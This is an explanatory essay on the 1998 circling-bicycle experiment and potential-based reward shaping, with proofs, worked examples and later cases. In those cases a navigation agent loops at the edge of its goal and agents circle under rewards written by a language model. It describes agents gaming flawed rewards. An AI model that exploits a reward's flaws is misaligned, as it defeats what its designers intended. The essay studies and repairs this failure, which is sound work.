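# The circling bicycle: what early reinforcement learning and AI alignment research each learned from it

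## The bicycle experiment and the ideas needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used it to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a distant goal. In their first attempts, they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the rider learned to ride in circles.

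Two research communities have since adopted the circling bicycle as an example. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly see a defect in the form of the extra reward, one that a designer can repair using a theorem from 1999 (the shaping reading). Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, see one case of a general rule that a system optimizing a faulty objective tends to exploit the fault (the alignment reading). Both readings are based on a few sentences in a nine-page conference paper, so the details of the experiment matter more than they usually would for an anecdote.

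### The simulated bicycle

The program that rides the bicycle is called the agent. Time passes in short steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action.

In the balancing task, the state consists of five numbers. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv's companion paper on the same bicycle, lists them as the angle of the handlebars, the speed at which that angle is changing, the bicycle's tilt from vertical, and the speed and acceleration of that tilt. To steer toward a goal, the agent also needs to know where the goal is. Each action combines a torque on the handlebars with a sideways shift of the rider's weight. There are three options for each, so the agent has nine possible actions.

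The simulation includes the weight shift for realism. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article for a Danish physics magazine, explains that a cyclist at a good speed often turns by leaning slightly into the bend. Unlike a real bicycle, the simulated one has a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations of motion and made the bicycle harder to ride.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. For the bicycle, the policy determines which of the nine moves to make when, for example, the frame is tilting left and the tilt is speeding up. At the start of training these choices are arbitrary, and the bicycle falls over almost at once.

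### Learning from falls

In the balancing task, the agent receives a reward of 0 at every step while the bicycle is up and −1 when it falls. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards discounted. Randløv used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward's weight falls by one per cent with each step of delay. A reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 460 steps away counts for about a hundredth as much.

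Because of the discount, longer rides score better. A fall on the tenth step gives a return of about −0.91, a fall on the hundredth about −0.37, and a ride that never ends in a fall gives 0. Without discounting, every ride that ended in a fall would score −1, however long it lasted. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, where "expected" means averaged over the chance events that affect each ride.

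This reward does not describe how to ride. Randløv's magazine article presents that as the main attraction of the method, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, and need not know the right action in any situation. The article also states that the method depends on the designer setting the rewards so that an agent that maximizes them will solve the task.

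A single −1 at the end of a ride is poor feedback, though. Suppose the rider turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way, then back, and the bicycle falls. Some of those moves may have caused the fall and others may have delayed it. The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), spreads the blame backwards in time. (The name comes from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.) Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, set out the steps. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. One step later it has a reward $r$, a new state $s'$ and a new action $a'$, and it computes how far off the estimate was:

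$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent then corrects the estimates for all the state-action pairs it has recently visited, each in proportion to a number called its eligibility trace. The trace is 1 for the pair just visited and is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each later step. In the bicycle experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\lambda$ was 0.95, so the correction for a move made ten steps before a fall was a little over half as large as the correction for the last move.

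The agent learned to balance, but slowly. The longest of its first 151 rides covered seven metres. Later it could ride 30 or 40 metres. After an average of about 500 falls, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometres at the simulated speed, at which point training stopped.

### A goal one kilometre away

The other task was to ride to a particular place. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), the target was 1,000 metres from the start, with no prescribed path between them.

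The obvious reward for this task, a positive number on arrival and a penalty for falling, doesn't help a beginner learn to reach the target. Even a straight ride there takes about six minutes, and a beginner falls within seven metres. Until a ride reaches the target, the arrival reward has no effect on the agent's estimates, so the agent rates a ride in the right direction no higher than a ride in the wrong one. Learning to balance first doesn't fully solve this, because a rider who can stay up for 2.8 kilometres still has no reason to head for the target rather than anywhere else.

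Researchers call such a reward sparse. Randløv and colleagues met an extreme case in a simulated double pendulum, two hinged rods that the agent had to swing up and balance on end with motors too weak to lift them directly. If the reward only distinguished being near upright from being anywhere else, an untrained agent had almost no chance of getting near upright, and they judged the task "effectively unlearnable" for a simple learner. They therefore had a hand-built controller take over for the final part of the task.

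Builders of bicycle robots still face the problem of sparse rewards. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the robot earns the task reward by standing still in a zone at the end of a trail. That reward is too sparse to learn from, so the designers add one for forward speed, up to a threshold. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a controller trained in simulation for use on a real bicycle. Its agent earns reward at every step for staying upright, matching a commanded speed and holding a commanded heading, so it doesn't have to reach a distant target by chance before it earns anything.

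The 1998 task was also difficult because, as Randløv and Alstrøm describe it, the learner had to solve two problems at once. Balancing and steering interfere with each other. Cook (2004) tried to ride a simulated bicycle by hand and at first suspected a bug in the simulator, because turning right required pushing the handlebars to the left. This is correct physics, because the bicycle must lean right to turn right, and it leans right only if its wheels first move left from under it. A novice who just points the front wheel at the goal is likely to fall.

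Their answer was shaping, a term from animal training. A trainer who wants a complicated behaviour rewards rough approximations of it and gradually asks for better ones. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) had just applied this process to a mobile robot. In reinforcement learning, shaping covers several ways of helping the learner. One is to divide the problem, as the 1998 system did by using one neural network to keep the balance and another to steer. Another is to change the simulated world, as Randløv (2000) described in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. A third is to give extra reward, which is the kind of shaping relevant to the bicycle's circles.

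The base reward is meant to express the task itself. For the bicycle, it consists of the penalty for a fall and the reward for arriving. The shaping reward is whatever the designer adds to make learning faster, here the reward for driving towards the goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, Klassen (2016) writes the base reward as $R$, the shaping reward as $F$, and the reward the agent learns from as $R + F$.

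### The circles

In the central passage, which Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that they at first rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius. They offer two explanations, that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour and that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle.

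If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal is far off to one side, it gets about 40 metres closer to the goal over half of each lap, and the agent earns reward for this. Over the other half, the bicycle moves those 40 metres away again, but the agent loses no reward. The lap ends with the bicycle in the same state as when it began, and the agent has more reward than before. Staying upright doesn't reduce the total, since the balancing reward is 0 per step. The agent can keep gaining reward this way for as long as the bicycle stays up.

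A positive reward cycle is a loop of states that an agent can repeat for a net gain on every lap. The bicycle experiment created one because its added reward encouraged movement toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a current set of test environments, uses a reward proportional to the distance gained toward the goal since the previous step, which turns negative when the agent moves away. The gains and losses therefore cancel over a full lap.

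Klassen reduces the case to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. A direct ride from the far end of the row collects 106. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth can exceed that total and keep collecting reward without limit, so it never has a reason to finish.

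Discounting can change whether repeating the cycle is optimal. At a discount factor of 0.99, endless shuttling in the same row is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so an optimal policy goes to the goal despite the cycle. At 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501, far more than the direct ride. A positive reward cycle gives the agent a net gain on each loop, but whether looping is the best policy depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward and on what the alternatives are worth.

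In the real experiment, a rider heading straight for the goal got a metre closer for every metre ridden, while a rider on a circle got closer by only the diameter for each circumference, or roughly a third as much. If the added reward was proportional to the metres gained, circling needed almost nineteen minutes to earn what a direct ride earned in six, before counting any reward for arrival. Circling is better only because the direct ride ends, and only for an agent that gives real weight to rewards many minutes away. With a discount of 0.99 per step and many steps per second, those rewards count for almost nothing. An agent with that discount and perfect knowledge of its reward would probably have headed for the goal.

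The physical remark matters because a steady circle is easy for a half-trained rider to do on a bicycle. Circling also earned reward, and nothing in the reward discouraged the half of each lap that led away from the goal. The agent probably settled into circling because it was both easy and rewarded, which doesn't imply that it had found the best possible way to exploit the reward. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task of balancing and reaching the goal.

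### The aim, the base reward and the shaping reward

The bicycle experiment involved three standards for judging a ride, and the same ride can be good or bad depending on which one is used. Later accounts often refer to "the reward" or "the objective" as if there were only one.

| Ride | What the designers wanted | Base reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, falls after 7 metres | No | Penalty for the fall | A little |
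| Circles near the start without falling | No | Nothing | Some on every lap |
| Reaches the goal | Yes | Reward for arriving | Some for each metre of the approach, until the ride ends |

The base reward ranks arriving above circling, as the designers did, because it gives nothing for a circle and something for arrival. Only the shaping reward favours circling indefinitely. At each step the agent received a single number, the sum of the two rewards, so it could not tell which part defined the task and which part was a hint.

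The designer also writes the base reward, which can differ from what the designer wants. For example, if the base reward consists only of a reward for arrival and a penalty for falling, without discounting, a rider who reaches the goal after an hour of detours scores the same as one who goes directly. Hardly anyone who asked for a ride to the goal would be equally pleased with both. A difference between the reward as written and what the designer wants is called a misspecification. It can occur in the base reward or the hint, and in the 1998 experiment it was in the hint.

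## The shaping reading: a defect in the form of the reward

Most reinforcement learning researchers treat the circling bicycle as a bug with a known fix. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards of the wrong form, and they proved which form is safe. The bicycle was the kind of failure that prompted their work, according to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. As an argument, the shaping reading goes like this:

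1. The base reward was right. A rider who maximized it would go to the goal.
2. The circling came only from the reward that the designers added for progress.
3. An added reward of the right form cannot make circling pay.
4. So the designers could repair the defect by changing the form of the added reward, without touching the base reward.

The base reward only has to rank arriving above circling to count as "right" here, and it does. If it had favoured circling, no change to the added reward would have helped.

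The claim about where the circling came from is also well supported, since Randløv and Alstrøm gave that diagnosis themselves. But with a discount factor of 0.99, circling was probably not the optimal policy for the 1998 rider. More likely, the added reward led the rider to circle while it was still learning. The 1999 theorem is about optimal policies, so applying the shaping reading to a partly trained rider also requires a result that Eric Wiewiora proved four years later.

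### A loop of four states

A small example shows the defect and the repair. States A, B, C and D form a loop, which the rider travels in that order. Every step carries a penalty of 1. The steps from A to B and from B to C lead towards the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each. The steps from C to D and from D back to A lead away from the goal and have no bonus. At C, the rider can also turn off to the goal. That step has a bonus of 3 and a base reward of 100, and it ends the ride.

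One lap gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The trip from A to the goal gives 2 + 2 + 102 = 106. Without discounting, 53 laps give as much reward as the trip, and the rider can still go to the goal afterwards.

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of circling for ever from A is

$$\frac{2 + 2\gamma - \gamma^2 - \gamma^3}{1 - \gamma^4}$$

and the value of the trip is $2 + 2\gamma + 102\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth about 51.5 and the trip about 104, so the best policy goes to the goal. At 0.999, circling is worth about 501 and the trip about 106.

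The break-even point is easiest to find at C, the only state where the rider has a choice. The rider can take 102 now, or ride another lap and face the same choice four steps later. The lap brings in slightly less than 2. The delay reduces the value of the 102 by $102(1-\gamma^4)$, which is roughly $408(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal when

$$-1 - \gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 = 102(1-\gamma^4)$$

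which gives a discount factor of about 0.9952. Below that, waiting costs more than a lap earns. Above it, the rider should circle for ever.

So the bonus misleads the more far-sighted agents. At the break-even discount factor, a reward takes about 143 steps to lose half its weight, compared with 69 at 0.99. A designer who tested the bonus at 0.99 and saw the rider reach the goal could then create the problem by raising the discount factor to handle longer rides, without changing the reward.

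### Charging for the way back

In this literature, the bicycle example usually appears alongside one about a soccer robot. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) takes the story from the 1999 paper. The robot received a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Vibrating moved it in a loop between two states, in contact with the ball and out of contact, and it was rewarded each time it made contact but not penalized for losing it.

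One possible remedy is to make the bonus smaller. Parr (2024) considers this for both cases in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, and calls it hard to get right. (Parr's version of the bicycle story has a bonus for balancing instead of progress, but the added reward still causes the problem.) In the four-state loop, any bonus below 2 would work, because each lap brings two bonuses and four step penalties. But that threshold depends on the penalty per step and the length of the loop. A real task has a great many loops, and the designer would have to find the most rewarding one. As Forbes and colleagues point out, reducing the added reward can also make it less useful as a hint, and in general it guarantees nothing.

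Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to charge the agent for going back. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states, where the agent gains reward by going uphill and loses it by going downhill. Suppose the soccer robot's potential is 1 when it is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact then gives it a reward of $\gamma$. If it loses contact one step later, it receives $-1$, which discounts to $-\gamma$, so the two rewards cancel and the robot gains nothing by vibrating.

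For the four-state loop, let the potentials be 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C, 3 at D and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

| Step or route | Base reward | Original bonus | Total with bonus | Change in potential | Total with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C to D | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| D to A | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
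| C to goal | 99 | 3 | 102 | −6 | 93 |
| One full lap | −4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| A to goal | 97 | 9 | 106 | 0 | 97 |

A beginner still gets the same encouragement on the first two steps. But a lap now loses 4 and the trip is worth 97, just as with no added reward.

This works for any ride, because each potential enters the sum twice with opposite signs. The rider receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on arriving in a state and pays $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later, when rewards count for $\gamma$ times as much. Over a ride from $s_0$ to $s_T$, everything in between cancels:

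$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the ride never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The added reward then totals $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the rider does.

The shaping rewards around a loop sum to exactly zero without discounting, but with discounting they may not, as Bahrpeyma points out. The common summary that a loop earns no shaping reward can therefore be false. Suppose the designer uses negative potentials that rise towards the goal: −9 at A, −6 at B, −3 at C, −6 at D and 0 at the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, the four added rewards on a lap are 3.06, 3.03, −2.94 and −2.91, which sum to 0.24. A designer who saw that in a log might think the bug had come back. But the discounted total of the added reward from A is exactly 9 whether the rider circles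 forever or goes to the goal, so the added reward doesn't favor circling.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to any environment in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. Let $R$ be the base reward and let $F$ have the potential form above. Then a policy is optimal for $R + F$ if and only if it is optimal for $R$, a property called policy invariance.

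Klassen gives the proof in full. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

The average, written $\mathbb{E}$, is over the possible next states $s'$. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. On the right, also add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and take it away again, this time inside the maximum. That is allowed because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$. The result is

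$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are $R + F$. If $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ stands for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, the equation becomes

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')\bigr]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With a discount factor below 1, it has only one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two bounded solutions were $d$, the equation would imply that they differ by at most $\gamma d$, so $d$ must be zero. Therefore $\hat{Q}$ gives the optimal values of the shaped task.

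The optimal value of each action with shaping is therefore its optimal value without shaping, minus $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, the same actions are optimal with or without shaping.

Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls short of the best possible return by 5 under the base reward also falls short by exactly 5 with shaping. So if a designer stops training early, with a policy that is only nearly optimal for the shaped reward, that policy is just as close to optimal for the task.

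Among other conditions, the proof requires the potential to stay within fixed limits. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows what can go wrong without them. On an endless road, a designer can write a reward of 1 for every step forward as a difference of potentials, provided the potential grows fast enough. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then never shrinks to zero, and the reward can lead an agent to continue past a better place to stop. This can't happen with a finite number of states.

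Without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end state eventually. The four-state loop doesn't meet this requirement because a rider can circle forever, so the undiscounted figures in the table illustrate the theorem but aren't a strict case of it. The conclusion still holds for the loop, because the total reward from endless circling falls without limit whether or not the designer adds the potentials.

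Any bounded potential is safe, but some guide learning much better than others. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of the best return available from each state as the potential. In the four-state example without discounting, those returns are 97 at A, 98 at B, 99 at C, 96 at D and 0 at the goal. With these as potentials, every correct step has a total reward of 0 and the wrong turn from C to D has −4, so the rider could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these numbers would already have solved the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, conclude that the practical aim is a good approximation.

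### Why the goal must have a potential of zero

In the repaired example, the step from C to the goal has an added reward of −6. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains why it is unsafe to give the goal the highest potential instead. A designer might well want to do so, because penalizing the rider for reaching the goal looks perverse.

When a ride ends after $N$ steps, the added reward comes to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The rider can't change the potential of the starting state, but its actions determine where and when the ride ends, so the potential of the final state acts as an extra reward for ending there. Shaping normally subtracts a state's potential when the rider leaves that state, but the rider never leaves the final state, so its potential is never subtracted.

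Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. The agent should choose the second state, but with shaping the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the wrong state whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is.

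A bicycle ride can also end in two ways, with an arrival or a fall. Suppose the designer bases the potential on closeness to the goal and lets a fallen bicycle keep the potential of the place where it fell. The rider then keeps the credit for all the progress made before the fall, so a reckless ride that crashes near the goal looks better than it should. Setting the potential to zero at every ending cancels that credit.

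Grześ had earlier proposed making the added reward zero on the last step. This fails because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. In the four-state example, the rider would finish with a surplus of 6. The same problem can arise in simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps, because the state the agent is in when time runs out becomes a final state for that run.

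An exception is that the goals can all share the same non-zero potential if there is no discounting and every policy ends at some goal, because the potential then adds the same amount to every return. Klassen's diagram of the repaired bicycle has a single goal with a potential of 9, which is harmless for this reason.

### What the theorem says about other added rewards

The other half of the theorem, necessity, is easy to overstate. As Lu and colleagues word it, if the added reward is not potential-based, there may exist an environment and a base reward for which the best policy changes. They proved both halves for games with any number of players, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the one-player case.

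They prove this by building one, following the 1999 proof. Suppose a rider in state 1 can go to state 3 directly or by way of state 2, and the ride ends in state 3. The direct route earns an added reward of $F(1,3)$. The detour earns $F(1,2) + \gamma F(2,3)$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the detour earns more:

$$\Delta = F(1,2) + \gamma F(2,3) - F(1,3)$$

If $\Delta$ were zero for every choice of states 1 and 2, $F$ would be potential-based, because setting $\Phi(s) = -F(s,3)$ gives $F(1,2) = \gamma\Phi(2) - \Phi(1)$. So if $F$ is not potential-based, $\Delta$ must be nonzero somewhere. Suppose it is positive there, and the base reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and zero for the detour. The direct route is better by $\Delta/2$ under the base reward alone, but the detour is better by $\Delta/2$ once $F$ is added. If $\Delta$ is negative, the same construction reverses the preference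 from the detour to the direct route.

The proof uses an environment chosen to suit the added reward, so the same reward may do no harm in the designer's own environment. The original bonus in the four-state loop is not potential-based, yet it does not change the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99. If the penalty for each step were 2 instead of 1, the rider would gain 6 in bonuses and lose 8 in penalties per lap, and should go to the goal at any discount factor. Grześ gives a more general exception. In tasks that never end, an added reward does no harm if its expected size is the same for every action in every state.

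Bahrpeyma therefore reads the necessity result as a statement about guarantees. No other form of added reward is safe in every environment, but a designer who knows enough about a particular environment may be able to use one safely. Randløv and Alstrøm had written their environment's equations of motion, so they knew a lot about it, but they didn't know which policies would work well under those equations. The purpose of the experiment was to find one. Designers are usually in that position, so a guarantee that holds in every environment is worth having.

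### Shaping as a first guess

None of this explains what would have happened to the 1998 rider, who was still learning and may never have been close to an optimal policy. Wiewiora's result is more helpful because it covers the whole course of learning.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives only the base reward, but each of its initial estimates $Q(s,a)$ is higher than the first learner's by $\Phi(s)$. If the two learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their estimates at every step.

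The proof compares their errors. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with base reward $r$, the learner with shaping computes

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

As long as the other learner's estimates are higher by exactly the potential, its error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr) - \bigl(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr)$$

These are the same quantity. When learning begins, the gap between the two sets of estimates equals the potential. Both sets then receive equal corrections, so the gap stays the same throughout learning.

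Suppose there is no discounting and both learners step from C to D for the first time. The learner with shaping starts from estimates of 0 and receives −1 for the step and −3 for the drop in potential, so its error is −4. The learner without shaping starts with an estimate of 6 at C, receives −1 for the step, and arrives at D, where its estimate is 3. Its error is −1 + 3 − 6, which is also −4.

The learners will also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, since the potential raises all of that state's estimates equally. Most of the usual rules work this way, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for an occasional random move, and softmax, under which an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimate.

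The equivalence gives another reason why the goal's potential should be zero, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A final state's true value is zero because nothing happens after it. The agent never acts there, so it cannot correct a wrong initial estimate.

Everywhere else, experience can correct the estimates, which is the main difference between a potential and the original bonus. A potential is a first guess about which states are good, and its influence fades as the agent learns. The bonus for progress was paid again on every lap, so more experience could only confirm that circling earned it.

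This supports the shaping reading even if circling was never the optimal policy in 1998. With a potential, the rider would have started out biased towards states near the goal, and it would have lost as much added reward on the half of each circle that led away from the goal as it gained on the other half, apart from small effects of discounting. The rider might still have circled for a while, because a steady circle is easy to ride, but the added reward would not have kept it circling. Wiewiora says the result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces, both of which the bicycle experiment used. The proof assumes a separate table entry for each state and action. Randløv and Alstrøm's system was close to that, because it divided the bicycle's continuous states into non-overlapping boxes and learned values for each box. Initial estimates in such a system can match a potential exactly only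 if the potential is constant within each box.

A bad first guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the outcomes of actions are certain, optimistic estimates keep that time polynomial. Parr says a terrible potential does limited damage because the optimal policy stays the same. But the agent still has to find that policy, and the theorem doesn't bound how long that will take.

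## How well the repair has worked in practice

The 1999 theorem establishes which added rewards are safe in every environment. The defect is solved only if designers use rewards of this form, those rewards help agents learn, and the guarantee about optimal policies is relevant to the policies that training actually finds.

### A loop at the edge of the goal

In image-goal navigation, a simulated robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to find where a given photograph was taken. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained such an agent with a reward from Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022). The agent got 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal, another 5 for facing the goal when it stopped, and −0.01 for every step. Two more terms guided it to the goal. One rewarded distance gained towards the goal and penalised distance lost. The other rewarded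 turning towards the goal, measured in radians, but only within the one-metre radius.

Without discounting, the distance term is a difference of potentials, so its gains and losses cancel. The angle term is not a difference of potentials, because it applies only inside the radius. The agent learned to enter the radius, turn to face the goal, walk out, turn back outside the radius, where turning away carried no penalty, and enter again. Half a turn inside the radius earns about 3.1. If a lap takes 30 steps, the step penalty subtracts only 0.3, so four laps earn more than the 10 for a perfect stop. As in 1998, the agent was rewarded for an approach but not penalized for undoing it.

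Yadav and colleagues traced the loop to the missing potential and repaired it, in line with the theorem, by setting the angle to its maximum, π, everywhere outside the radius. An agent that walks out then loses all the reward it gained by turning.

With the largest network, the repair raised the success rate from 76.5 to 82.0 per cent. A second score, which gives less credit for successes that took a longer route than necessary, rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures probably understate the damage the original reward did, because they come from the point in each training run where the success rate was highest. With the original reward, the agent began to exploit the angle term after about 300 million steps, and its reward then rose sharply while its success rate fell.

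With a smaller network, the repair made the routes more efficient but left the success rate almost unchanged (60.6 per cent before, 59.9 after). Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it only shows up in large enough experiments. If so, a designer can't rule out the flaw in a reward of this kind by testing it on a weaker agent.

### Rewards without a guarantee

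The navigation reward had one faulty term among several sound ones, but many designers don't use potentials at all. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state. Direct shaping is easy to write because it needs only the present state.

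Language models now write reward functions too. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and asked it for a reward function in Python. They did not require the potential form, and they point out that the rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. In one task, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collecting this reward, and completed the task about 5 per cent of the time.

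That was among the worst cases. Agents completed this task 2.3 per cent of the time with no added reward and 58.3 per cent on average with rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt, though results varied enormously between runs. In an easier task that involved avoiding lava, the single-attempt rewards reduced the success rate from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues debugged the reward function by training an agent briefly, comparing its reward with its success rate, and warning the model if the reward was high but success was low. The model then rewrote the function, up to three times. Success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6 per cent. It was 68.6 per cent when the model received only the numbers, and 87.6 per cent when it received a fixed list of common mistakes without the specific warnings.

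The warnings were also sometimes wrong. On another task with a key, switching off the check for high reward and low success raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, though each figure comes from only three runs. Debugging can evidently find rewards that work without relying on a theorem. But it needs a trial run for each candidate reward and a success rate to compare the reward with, whereas a designer can check on paper whether a term is a difference of potentials.

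Some designers don't want policy invariance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards that developers add when training language models, including rewards for keeping answers to a suitable length, following a format, and writing in a particular style. A developer who adds a reward for short answers usually wants the best policy to change. The theorem is useful when the base reward already expresses the whole task, but here the base reward leaves out some of what the developer wants.

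### A running robot

Jeon and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping by training a simulated humanoid robot to control ten leg joints and run at commanded speeds. The base reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. They then added three shaping terms, which encouraged the robot to keep its torso upright, its body 0.6 metres above the ground, and its legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. One version gave these terms as direct rewards at every step, while the other used the same three quantities as potentials.

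Over ten training runs with each reward, the potentials sped up learning only marginally. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but mostly on grid worlds and other small problems. The final scores were also close, with the potential version slightly ahead. But the variance between its runs was lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

The larger benefit was that potentials tolerated badly chosen weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With large weights on the direct rewards, the robot pursued the hints at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Changing the weights affected the potential version much less. Potentials also let the robot depart from a hint that was somewhat off. Even at the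 tuned weights, the robot with direct rewards ran with its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had picked by hand, while the robot with potentials ran at 0.639 metres and scored slightly better on the base reward.

The design did not quite meet the theorem's conditions. It left the discount factor out of the potential term because including it made training unstable, although the learner still discounted future rewards at 0.99. Including the discount can penalize small improvements. If a robot improves its potential from 1 to 1.005, for example, the correct added reward is 0.99 × 1.005 − 1, or about −0.005. Over a whole run, such penalties do not affect which policy is best, but they make the added reward harder to learn from.

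Leaving out the discount has a cost that a designer can work out exactly:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term is the safe form, and the remainder is a direct reward with a weight of 0.01 when the discount factor is 0.99. That weight is tiny compared with the weights of 1 to 5 that the hints had in the direct version of the experiment. The corrected navigation reward also omits the discount. Its remainder is a small penalty at each step for being far from the goal or facing the wrong way, which still pushes the agent in the right direction.

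The experiment also bears on how far a theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained robot. Without shaping, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inwards, probably because this kept it from falling early in training, and it often fell when turning at speed. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If every training run had found an optimal policy, adding potentials could hardly have made such a difference, apart from the effect of the small remainder. More likely, training settled on a mediocre gait without shaping and a better one with it.

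Klassen extended the theorem to policies that are not optimal, and the extension covers how a designer should score a half-trained robot. It can't be used to predict which gait a given amount of training will produce, and a potential is useful mainly because it can change that gait.

### Paying for steps of reasoning

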